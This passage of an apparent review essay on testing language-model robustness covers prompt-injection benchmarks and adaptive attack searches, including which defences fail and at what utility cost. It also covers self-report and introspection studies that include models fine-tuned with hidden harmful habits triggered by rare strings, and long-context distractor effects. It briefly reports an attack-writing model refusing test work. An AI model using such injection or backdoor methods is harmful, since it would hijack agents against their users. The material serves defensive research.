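PromptLocate tries to find the injected passage and remove it, while MetaSecAlign 8B is trained to ignore instructions in the material it processes. The attack nearly always worked on the undefended model, even with only the abstract, so the extra pages helped the attack mainly by weakening the defences. A developer who tested MetaSecAlign 8B on abstracts alone would have concluded that it blocked every attack. The threat model should therefore include a document's benign text, even though the attacker didn't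 write it.

Liu and colleagues don't know why the defences weaken. The added text may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, or it may change the relative positions of the trusted and injected instructions. Liu and colleagues also ran each job without an attack, which provides a baseline for the attack success rate. GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the code changes without an injection, so an attack that gets 34% of them approved has had very little effect.

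The benchmark uses mostly fixed attacks, involves no agents with tools, and tests mainly small or older models, though it includes GPT-5.6. One fixed attack succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 61% of cases, averaged over the four jobs, compared with 8% without an attack. Saturated scores on the older static benchmarks evidently don't carry over to long documents, where a model can fail without a search for the worst context.

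### Objections to adaptive tests

Searching for the worst context is expensive. Nasr and colleagues note that one standard method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to optimise one 20-token string. Wang and colleagues stopped their search after 12 rounds to stay within budget. Testers can't reliably save money by searching on a cheap model and reusing the results. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, although searching directly against GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time.

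The score also depends on the search method and on the model that writes the attacks. Against the same small model, Hofer and colleagues got a success rate of 45.2% with one search method and 24.1% with another. Wang and colleagues reached at least 50% with three language models writing the attacks but only 29% with a GPT model, because it often refused to write them. Testing with only that model would have made the target look safer than it was. The adaptive score can also be too low. AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the static attack because it required each new text to differ from all the examples it started from. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked, so the higher of the two scores is the better estimate of the worst case.

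People are often better than programs at finding contexts that make a model fail. On a selection of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. But nobody can rerun a competition with the same people knowing only what they knew the first time, and Ma and colleagues object that attacks made with human help can't be reproduced or scaled. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that companies update their closed models without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system. Publishing the successful attacks helps others check a result, but the published attacks are only a static test for the next defence.

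A search that finds nothing is the most difficult case to interpret. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, presented a training method that reduced the success rate of static attacks on a Gemma model in AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%. They also tried an adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence every attempt scored zero, so the search had no indication of what to improve. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", left the runs out of their results and limited their claims to static attacks.

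A search that finds no failures is informative only if the same search can find them in some other system, so a tester should also run it on an undefended system that is known to be vulnerable. Even then, the search can't bound the failure rate the way random sampling can. If 300 randomly drawn contexts produce no failures, the failure rate in the population they came from is probably below 1%, but the attempts in a search are not a random sample of what future attackers will write. Nasr and colleagues accept this limitation and hold that the most a test can do is try hard to break a defence and fail.

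An argument from a system's design can sometimes go further than a search. Ma and colleagues point out that some defences use rules to track where information came from and prevent outside text from triggering sensitive actions. Rewording the text does not help an attacker against these defences as long as the rules are correct, so the tester has to check the rules.

People also disagree about whether an attacker's effort should count. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, and they would not consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of processors could break it in 24 hours. Someone protecting a restaurant-booking agent might reasonably be satisfied with that defence, since few attackers would use that much computing power to move a reservation. Results reported with the search budget are useful to both.

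### Why security needs a utility score

A model that refuses every request is perfectly secure and useless. In prompt injection the user has done nothing wrong and still needs the email summarised or the bill paid, so a test has to measure utility, the share of users' tasks that the system completes. Wang and colleagues did this for eight defences. These are some of their results on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent:

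| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% |

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. DRIFT restricts the agent to actions that fit the user's request, and CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads anything from outside. CaMeL was easily the most secure, but it also prevented most of the work. On a second set of tasks, done through the command line, it scored zero on both measures. Wang and colleagues note that difficulties in delivering the attack text to CaMeL also affected its results, so its zeros don't reflect its strength alone. None of the defences they tested combined strong security with strong utility.

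Detectors have the same problem in another form. On the synthetic research papers in LongPIBench, a detector called DataSentinel caught every injected paper only because it flagged every paper, including the clean ones.

A defense's utility needs to be measured under attack as well as on clean tasks. Dhouib and colleagues tested a filter, PromptGuard 2, that reduced attack success on the Gemma model from 39.5% to 16.1% and left utility on clean tasks unchanged at 84.5%. But under attack, the agent completed 42.9% of users' tasks with the filter and 64.0% without it. With the filter, planted hostile text hijacked the agent less often but more often kept it from finishing the user's task.

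A defence can also harm a model's performance on tasks outside the security test. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled the length of a Nemotron model's training with SecAlign++, an existing method, attack success in AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a test of short Python programs fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 19 models, reports that the effect of its best single defence on utility varied from model to model, so a developer can't assume that a defence will have the same effect on another model.

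## The view that a model can be asked about its own stability

Controlled tests, realistic tasks and adversarial searches all require building a stressed context and running the model in it. It takes less work to describe the context to the model and ask what it would do. For example, a developer could ask whether the model would still find the notice period in a lease that came after 300 pages of other leases, or whether it would abandon a correct answer if a user insisted the answer was wrong.

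Asking a model about itself costs little, which is one reason Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) call questionnaires appealing in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Asking can also cover situations that are hard to stage. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), whose own controlled comparison gave mostly negative results, note in *Strangers to Themselves* that long interactions with tools and several parties are expensive to build and difficult to measure faithfully. Some failures occur only in contexts that no tester would think to try. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) give the example of a model that writes insecure code only when a particular rare string appears in the prompt. A fixed set of tests will almost certainly miss the string, but a model that could describe its own habits might reveal the behaviour.

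The most ambitious argument is that a model may have information about itself that an observer doesn't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You know whether you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a medical measurement. Philosophers call this privileged access. If a model had it, testers could save a great deal of work by asking the model about itself.

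### Four things to ask for

A self-report is any model output about the model's own behaviour, confidence or stability. There are at least four kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| Self-report | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| General description of character | "Do long documents easily mislead you?" | The description matches behaviour across many situations |
| Forecast for a given case | "Would you find the notice period behind 300 more pages?" | The model behaves as forecast when a tester runs the case |
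| Confidence in one answer | "How sure are you that the notice period is 60 days?" | Of many answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% are right |
| Account of present internal state | "Is something in this text pulling you towards another answer?" | The report changes to match when a tester changes the internal state |

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A model might forecast its refusals accurately but describe its internal processing inaccurately. Researchers have to check a forecast in a fresh context, because a model that can see its own forecast may act to match it. They can't check stated confidence against a single answer, because an answer given with 80% confidence could be right or wrong.

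### What an outsider could have inferred

Accuracy alone doesn't show self-knowledge. A model that predicts it will refuse to help build a bomb is probably right, but anyone familiar with chat models would predict the same. A report therefore usually counts as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could infer from the same information.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a model learning about its internal states in a way that is more reliable than any method available to an outsider with no inside knowledge who uses the same amount of computation or less. The paper imagines an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can correctly report that he has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

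Song and colleagues asked four models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then to judge whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the true setting. They were no more accurate about themselves than other models that had only read the sentence, and neither did better than chance. The models were evidently judging the style of the text, which the other models could also see.

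A report that fails this test may still be useful, for example if asking the model is easier than finding an informed outsider. But a buyer can't use it to learn how one model differs from others of its kind, which a robustness score is supposed to show.

### Forecasts of behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of privileged access to behaviour. They recorded how Llama 70B completed many short prompts, then trained it on questions about those completions, such as what the second character of its output would be. They trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama's behaviour. They then asked both models about Llama's responses to prompts from datasets that neither had seen in training, without letting them reason in writing before answering.

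Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, which rules out the explanation that one was simply the better predictor. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

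Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about the new behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's responses had changed, its forecasts of its own responses matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

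These advantages are real, but they appeared on tasks that have little to do with robustness. When the trained models had to predict a property of a longer response, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. In the test closest to a stressed context, which involved predicting whether a model would be swayed by a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", a model had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

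*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to judge claims about how they or the other model would behave. The model trained on the other's record did as well as the one trained on its own. The models' small size may partly explain this, since GPT-3.5, the weakest model that Binder and colleagues tested, had a self-advantage of only 0.8 points. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the further problem that training a model to forecast itself may teach it a special-purpose skill and reveal nothing about what it could do before the training.

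Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, avoid this difficulty by testing models without extra training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of the model's own coming response;
- forecasting what it would conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step;
- recognising which of several similar prompts produced one of its responses;
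- writing clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word.

On average, models did better at these tasks when the target was themselves rather than another model (p = 0.021). This is modest evidence of privileged access, but the scores are hard to interpret because the main text and appendix describe the tasks differently. Scores on the word task ranged from 38.2% to 60.4%. The main text describes predicting any of the first ten words, but the appendix gives only the first three, which would be easier. For the recognition task, the main text describes five candidate prompts, but the appendix prints a version with three. Most models scored between 36% and 47%, which is about twice chance with five options but only slightly above chance with three.

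The dilemma task is the most relevant to long work, because the model has to forecast the outcome of a process it hasn't yet carried out. Naphade and colleagues had each model reason through a dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two options. They compared this average with the model's forecast and with its immediate answer to the dilemma. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as definitive evidence that models have access to their long-term behaviour. A simpler explanation is that asking for a forecast made the model consider the dilemma more broadly, and they did find that another model's attention spread over more of the text. Asking a second model to forecast GPT-5.2's conclusions would help decide between the two explanations.

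A model can also help someone else make the forecast. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed a predictor model how another model had classified one case, such as a patient who might have heart disease. The predictor then had to guess the classification of a slightly different patient, first without the other model's explanation and then with it. They score the improvement as a share of what was possible:

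normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor improves from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is the best evidence here that an untrained model's explanations contain information about the model that other models can't provide.

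Individual explanations are unsafe to rely on, since between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men to spare four women, and its explanation gave a preference against taking active measures as the reason. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, its answer was to swerve. The paired cases were also short and differed in only a few details, so the gain might not hold for a case with 300 added pages.

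### Knowing when it will refuse

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals, a behavior developers care about. He wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, plus paraphrases. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then received the same request in a fresh context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 95.7% of its responses correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

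Accuracy mixes up two abilities, so Gondil also reports sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A hit is a refusal that the model forecast, and a false alarm is a forecast refusal that didn't happen. To get d′, z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, and the false-alarm value is subtracted from the hit value. A model with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.6. Llama's d′ was 3.29, well above GPT-5.2's 2.40, so it was better at telling apart the requests it would refuse and those it would answer. Its forecasts were still less accurate because it predicted refusal far too often.

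Easy cases account for much of the high accuracy. On requests that a model refused 20 to 40% of the time, where a forecast would be most useful, accuracy fell to 77.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% for GPT-5.2. Gondil also didn't compare the models' forecasts with an outsider's, and even a very simple outside forecast would have done well. He reports refusal rates of 0.3% at the third level of harm and 57% at the fourth. If the models accepted everything on the first two levels and refused everything on the fifth, someone who knew only the level and guessed "refuse" for the top two would be right about 93% of the time.

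The confidence ratings were a useful guide to accuracy for some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating to 85.4% of its forecasts, and 98.3% of those were correct, so a developer could send only the lower-rated forecasts to a human reviewer. Llama's top-rated forecasts were correct only 76.3% of the time, a lower rate than for its forecasts overall. Confidence ratings therefore need checking on each model before anyone uses them.

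Gondil acknowledges that his fresh contexts lacked the conversation history of real deployments. In the terms used for robustness scores, he measured forecasts of behaviour in the baseline condition. He did not test whether a model can forecast that it will give way after forty turns of pressure.

### Reports about internal states

A model's account of its present internal state can't be checked against behaviour alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements for such an account. It must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must run through the model's internal processing, not through reading its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state before describing it, though the experiments give only indirect evidence that models do this.

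Lindsey uses a method called concept injection to create a known internal state in a model. He records the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on a prompt that mentions a word such as "bread". He then subtracts the average activations for other words, and the difference represents the concept. He adds this difference to the activations during an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The model succeeds if its answer reports the injection before naming the concept, and names the concept correctly.

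Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection point and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported a thought. The injections also didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on hostile contexts, where a user may insert a reply that the model never gave. He inserted a random word as the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had injected the matching concept into its activations beforehand, it more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Its answers evidently depended on some trace of its earlier processing, and that trace can be falsified.

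Training affects how much models report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at first and 63.8% after the experimenters removed the internal direction associated with refusals. False reports also rose, from zero to 7.3%. The paper suggests that models learn in training to deny having thoughts, which hides part of their ability to detect injections.

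It is less clear what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can notice something odd without identifying it, and that they often guess common words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* questions whether even accurate detection involves a representation of the model's own state, since sensitivity to irregularity alone could produce the same answers.

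In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues compared a model's reports about its own activations with an outside classifier's readings of them. They disturbed the activations for one of nine short sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. The model was right 89.6% of the time, while a simple classifier trained on a few hundred labelled examples of the activations reached 99.1%. When they made the disturbance a few layers later, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. Because a simple classifier could read the information, reporting it doesn't require broad access to the model's own computation. Predicting that an answer will change as a context grows would require much more.

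### Descriptions of character and specific intentions

A model's general descriptions of itself are the easiest self-reports to collect, but by default they are mostly stock phrases about being helpful and harmless. To get past these phrases, Kutsyk and Zieliński used seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden habits, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but not to others. For each version, they trained a small add-on that kept the internal pattern of the habit active while the model answered general questions about itself. The answers revealed the habit in all seven versions.

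An earlier add-on, from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), is trained once and then applied to new models. In the same comparison, its success rate ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the habit. Where it failed, it described a wrong habit more than 95% of the time, so a developer would have received a false answer rather than a warning that the method hadn't worked. The newer add-on requires the model's weights and its fine-tuning data, which usually only the developer has.

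Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether ordinary questionnaires predict models' behaviour. They gave 11 models questions from the Big Five, a standard inventory of broad traits such as agreeableness, and questions based on the psychological theory of planned behaviour, which cover a person's attitudes and intentions towards one specific act. The models then did four tasks, and the researchers correlated the models' answers with their behaviour across 54 variations of each model's settings and instructions. They ran everything twice, once with the questionnaire and task in the same conversation and once in separate conversations.

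The Big Five predicted nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 in the expected direction. The table gives the correlations for the specific questions.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' wrong answers) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

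Within one conversation, the correlation between what models report and what they do averages 0.40 across the first three tasks, about as high as comparable correlations in people. Including implicit bias lowers the average to 0.25, because models gave more stereotyped answers when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this reversal, based on studies of people, but a developer who believed the reports would have been misled.

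A model's self-report may match its behaviour because training shaped both, in which case the two should still match when measured in separate conversations, as they largely did for honesty. They may also match because the questionnaire primes the model to act in line with what it has just read and written. For sycophancy, the models answered the questionnaire fairly similarly whether the behavioural test was in the same conversation or a separate one (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in the two arrangements was unrelated (−0.02). The questionnaire's presence in the context had changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

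Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the correlation between self-reports and behaviour. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Within one conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 235B had similar correlations, at 0.75 and 0.72. In separate conversations, Haiku's correlation was 0.65 and Qwen's was −0.14.

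## Does length itself lower accuracy, or does the added text?

A model's score can change with the length of its context for at least five reasons:

- The extra tokens may do harm simply by being there, whatever they contain.
- Some of the added text may resemble the signal and lead the model to the wrong passage.
- The signal may land in a part of the context that the model uses poorly, such as the middle.
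- The tester may have made the short inputs by cutting long ones, and cut out part of the signal.
- The model may reason for less time before it answers.

If extra tokens lower accuracy whatever they contain, a law firm asking a model about a lease should cut even unrelated pages from the file it provides. If only passages that resemble the relevant one lower accuracy, the firm can leave the unrelated pages in and concentrate on removing old drafts of the lease.

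### An attempt to isolate length

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length on accuracy. For each short problem, they put the evidence at the start of the context and the question at the end, with filler between them. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), short programming exercises (HumanEval) and a task they designed, in which the model adds three of 50 listed numbers.

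A model might fail such a problem because it can't find the evidence. To check this, Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the evidence and the question in a separate run, and counted only perfect copies as successes. With contexts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, yet its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

The filler in that run consisted of essays, which could have distracted the model. Du and colleagues next used blank space instead. Finally they masked the filler, which means that they blocked the model from attending to it at all. The model could then read only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the two were still 30,000 positions apart. Scores fell anyway:

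| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Another test put the evidence right next to the question, with blank space before both. Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20% and Mistral's by up to 17%, so the distance between evidence and question can't fully explain the drop.

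Three commercial models, tested only with blank space, mostly lost less accuracy. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task, and Gemini 2.0's results ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 6.2. Claude lost about 5 or 6 points on three tasks and 67.6 on the exam questions. The 67.6-point loss left Claude at 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. Claude's results for adding numbers are also identical to its results for programming at every length, which looks like a copying error. The evidence for a large effect of length therefore comes almost entirely from two small open models.

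### Masked text and blank space are not neutral

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the masking experiment on two other open models and found a similar loss, 11 to 18 points on MMLU with 30,000 masked tokens. Liu then added a control, using a simpler task, in which the same filler stayed visible. The context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.

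At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, answered correctly in 96 to 99% of trials with visible filler but only 48 to 54% with masked filler. If length were the cause, visible filler should have lowered accuracy at least as much. Liu suggests that masking leaves a long gap in the position numbering, of a kind absent from the model's training. The same problem may have affected the original study, where Llama's HumanEval score fell by 50 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible blank space.

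Blank space is also a poor control. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% when neutral text extended the context to about 4,000 tokens, and 36.0% when blank space did. Thousands of spaces in a row are probably as unusual an input for a model as a gap in its position numbers.

These results remove much of the support for a pure length effect, but they don't rule one out. Looking up a code is easier than solving a problem, and Liu did not run MMLU with visible filler beyond 4,000 tokens.

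### How misleading text competes with the signal

Before a language model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. This mechanism, called attention, suggests why the content of added text might matter more than its amount:

weight on the signal = e^s / (e^s + sum of e^t over all other tokens)

Here s is the relevance score the model gives the signal, and t is the score of each other token. Suppose the signal is one token with a score of 5, among 1,000 unrelated tokens that each score −5. The signal gets 96% of the weight. Adding another 1,000 unrelated tokens would lower that to 92%, but adding one look-alike token with a score of 5 instead would lower it to 49%. Real models run many of these computations in parallel, so this arithmetic is only a guide.

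Liu tested the idea by replacing the neutral filler with sentences in the same format as the signal, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11 and 21%. But Liu drew the nouns in these sentences at random from a list of 51, so a context of 32,000 tokens contained on average about 50 sentences that gave the river a different code. No reader could tell which code was right, and the scorer accepted only one. Some of the shorter contexts contained no rival code for the river. Across five models, accuracy was 97 to 100% in those contexts and 25 to 52% in contexts with at least one rival. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effect of contradiction, since sentences that only looked like the signal did little harm.

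Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, avoided this problem. Their hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question, and they used a model to remove any that contained the answer. They kept the context at a fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens, and varied only the share of hard distractors. They filled the rest with random passages or a repeated sentence about grass and sky. Much of the drop in accuracy came as the share of hard distractors rose from zero to 10%. On one set of questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop occurred in that range, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline.

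The attention formula predicts this shape, because the first few look-alikes reduce the weight on the signal, while later ones mostly reduce the weight on other look-alikes. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that the harm can level off even sooner. Irrelevant text before a question suppressed the right answer about as much at 50 tokens as at 300.

Gao and colleagues found that removing hard distractors helped substantially only when almost none were left. When more remained, filtering helped mainly by shortening the context, so length had some effect even in this study. Someone who filters search results before giving them to a model may therefore gain very little by removing half of the misleading passages.

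### Evidence from larger models

Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025), a study for Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The needle, the sentence containing the answer, said the advice was to write every week. A typical distractor attributed different advice to a college professor. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the context. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

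Hong and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays into random order. All 18 models did better on the shuffled text. Shuffling changed neither the length nor the sentences themselves, so the number of tokens and the topic can't explain the difference. The researchers had expected the opposite, since an odd sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay, and they have no explanation for the result.

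Chroma's most realistic test used 306 questions about past chats. Every model did better when it received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when it received the whole history of about 113,000 tokens. But the whole history adds length, distracting text and the need to search, so the test can't show which of these lowered accuracy. Chroma also has a commercial interest in finding that models work better with a few well-chosen passages, because its software selects passages. It published its code, so others can check the results.

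Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, measured the damage across a wider range of work. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, takes 11 existing tests and adds a random document, a random chat or a hard distractor that a model wrote for the particular question. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's averages:

| Added to the context | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8 |
| Random document | 70.8 |
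| Random chat | 62.5 |
| Hard distractor | 48.0 |

The averages are harmonic means, which a few low scores can pull down sharply. An ordinary average of the same results still falls from 80.2 to 57.0 with hard distractors. The loss also varied widely by task. Gemini fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. A misleading document does most harm when the model is supposed to take its answer from documents.

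Some of this harm comes from training. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model report from November, describes a model trained on long inputs where the supplied documents always contained the answer. When Yandex then asked it factual questions and added related documents that did not contain the answers, its score was 30 to 40% lower than without documents. Adding training examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%, so most of it can't have been an unavoidable effect of longer input.

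Training on examples with distractors doesn't always work. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on such examples, its average score with hard distractors fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded the model for picking out the useful information raised the average to 33.4.

### Where the signal sits

Older models were known to use the start and end of a long context better than the middle. If added filler pushes the relevant information towards the middle, a position effect will look like a length effect.

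*Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) varied position and length separately by inserting invented facts into Balzac's novels at ten depths for each of ten context lengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found the facts almost perfectly at every depth, while GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% at the midpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the well-known weakness with facts in the middle of the context, drawing the right inference from them only about half the time and doing better when they were near the end. Position evidently affects some models and not others, which fits with Hong and colleagues finding no notable effect across 11 positions in their simple needle test.

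The wording of the prompt can also lower accuracy. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told GPT-5 mini to say so when the text did not contain an answer. With the context window full, this instruction lowered the model's recall of stated facts from 89% to 72%, because it often refused to answer when the facts lay deep in the text. A tester who saw only the lower score might attribute it to the length of the text or the position of the facts.

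*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a small experiment that varied the answer's position and the amount of text separately. A single model answered questions from 20 documents, with the answer in different places, and was most accurate when the answer came first. With the answer kept first, going from 10 documents to 30 barely lowered accuracy. Thirty documents is a short context by current standards, and the result may not hold for longer ones.

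### When shortening the input removes the answer

Some testers start with a long input and shorten it. If the score falls, they may conclude that the model needed the longer context. In August 2026 Arjmandi, in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, showed how misleading this can be. The method has five steps:

1. Choose test items whose answer follows from an identifiable part of the text.
2. Mark that part as the signal. In BABILong, which hides a short story in book text, a program recognises the story's sentences by their small, fixed vocabulary. In GraphWalks, it marks every link that starts from a point the search can reach.
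3. Check the marking against the answer key. For GraphWalks, the marked links gave the right answer on all 550 items.
4. Shorten each input to 75%, 50% and 25% of its length in two ways, once by deleting the middle, whatever it contains, and once by deleting only distractors.
5. Run the model on every version and compare each item's score with its own score at full length.

The table gives the results on BABILong at 25% of the original length, on a scale from 0 to 1.

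| Model | Full input (approximate) | Change after cutting the middle | Change after cutting only distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | −0.613 | +0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | −0.433 | +0.008 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | −0.175 | +0.104 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | −0.138 | +0.083 |

After the middle cut, only 0.8% of items still contained the complete story, so the models were mostly answering questions whose answers had been removed. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell the most because it had been the highest before the cut. On GraphWalks, the middle cut lowered every model's score by between 0.35 and 0.43, while cutting only distractors did not significantly change any model's score.

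The two smaller Claude models scored higher on BABILong when distractors were removed, while the two strongest models stayed flat. Arjmandi attributes the flat scores to a ceiling effect, which fits GPT-5.5 but not Opus 4.7, which had plenty of room to improve at 0.72. On the task that needs two facts, Opus scored 0.90 with no book text and about 0.40 at 32,000 tokens. It scored 0.35 when those contexts were cut to a quarter of their length with the story left intact. There were only 20 items of each kind, but the pattern is consistent with the first few thousand tokens of book text causing most of the drop in accuracy. The flat score would then show that removing some of the text doesn't help, not that the text is harmless.

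The experiment is fairly small. Each model answered 240 BABILong items, and a quarter of them contained no book text, so they had no distractors to cut. The median BABILong input was about 7,000 tokens. GraphWalks had 50 items with a median of about 68,000 tokens, and no input came near a million. Cutting distractors also shortens the input, so the gains for Sonnet and Haiku could come from less distraction or from fewer tokens.

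### Shorter reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) reported in *Reasoning Shift* that irrelevant context shortens this reasoning. They gave five models 400 olympiad mathematics problems, first alone and then after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data. The problem came last, so the models could easily find it.

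| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |

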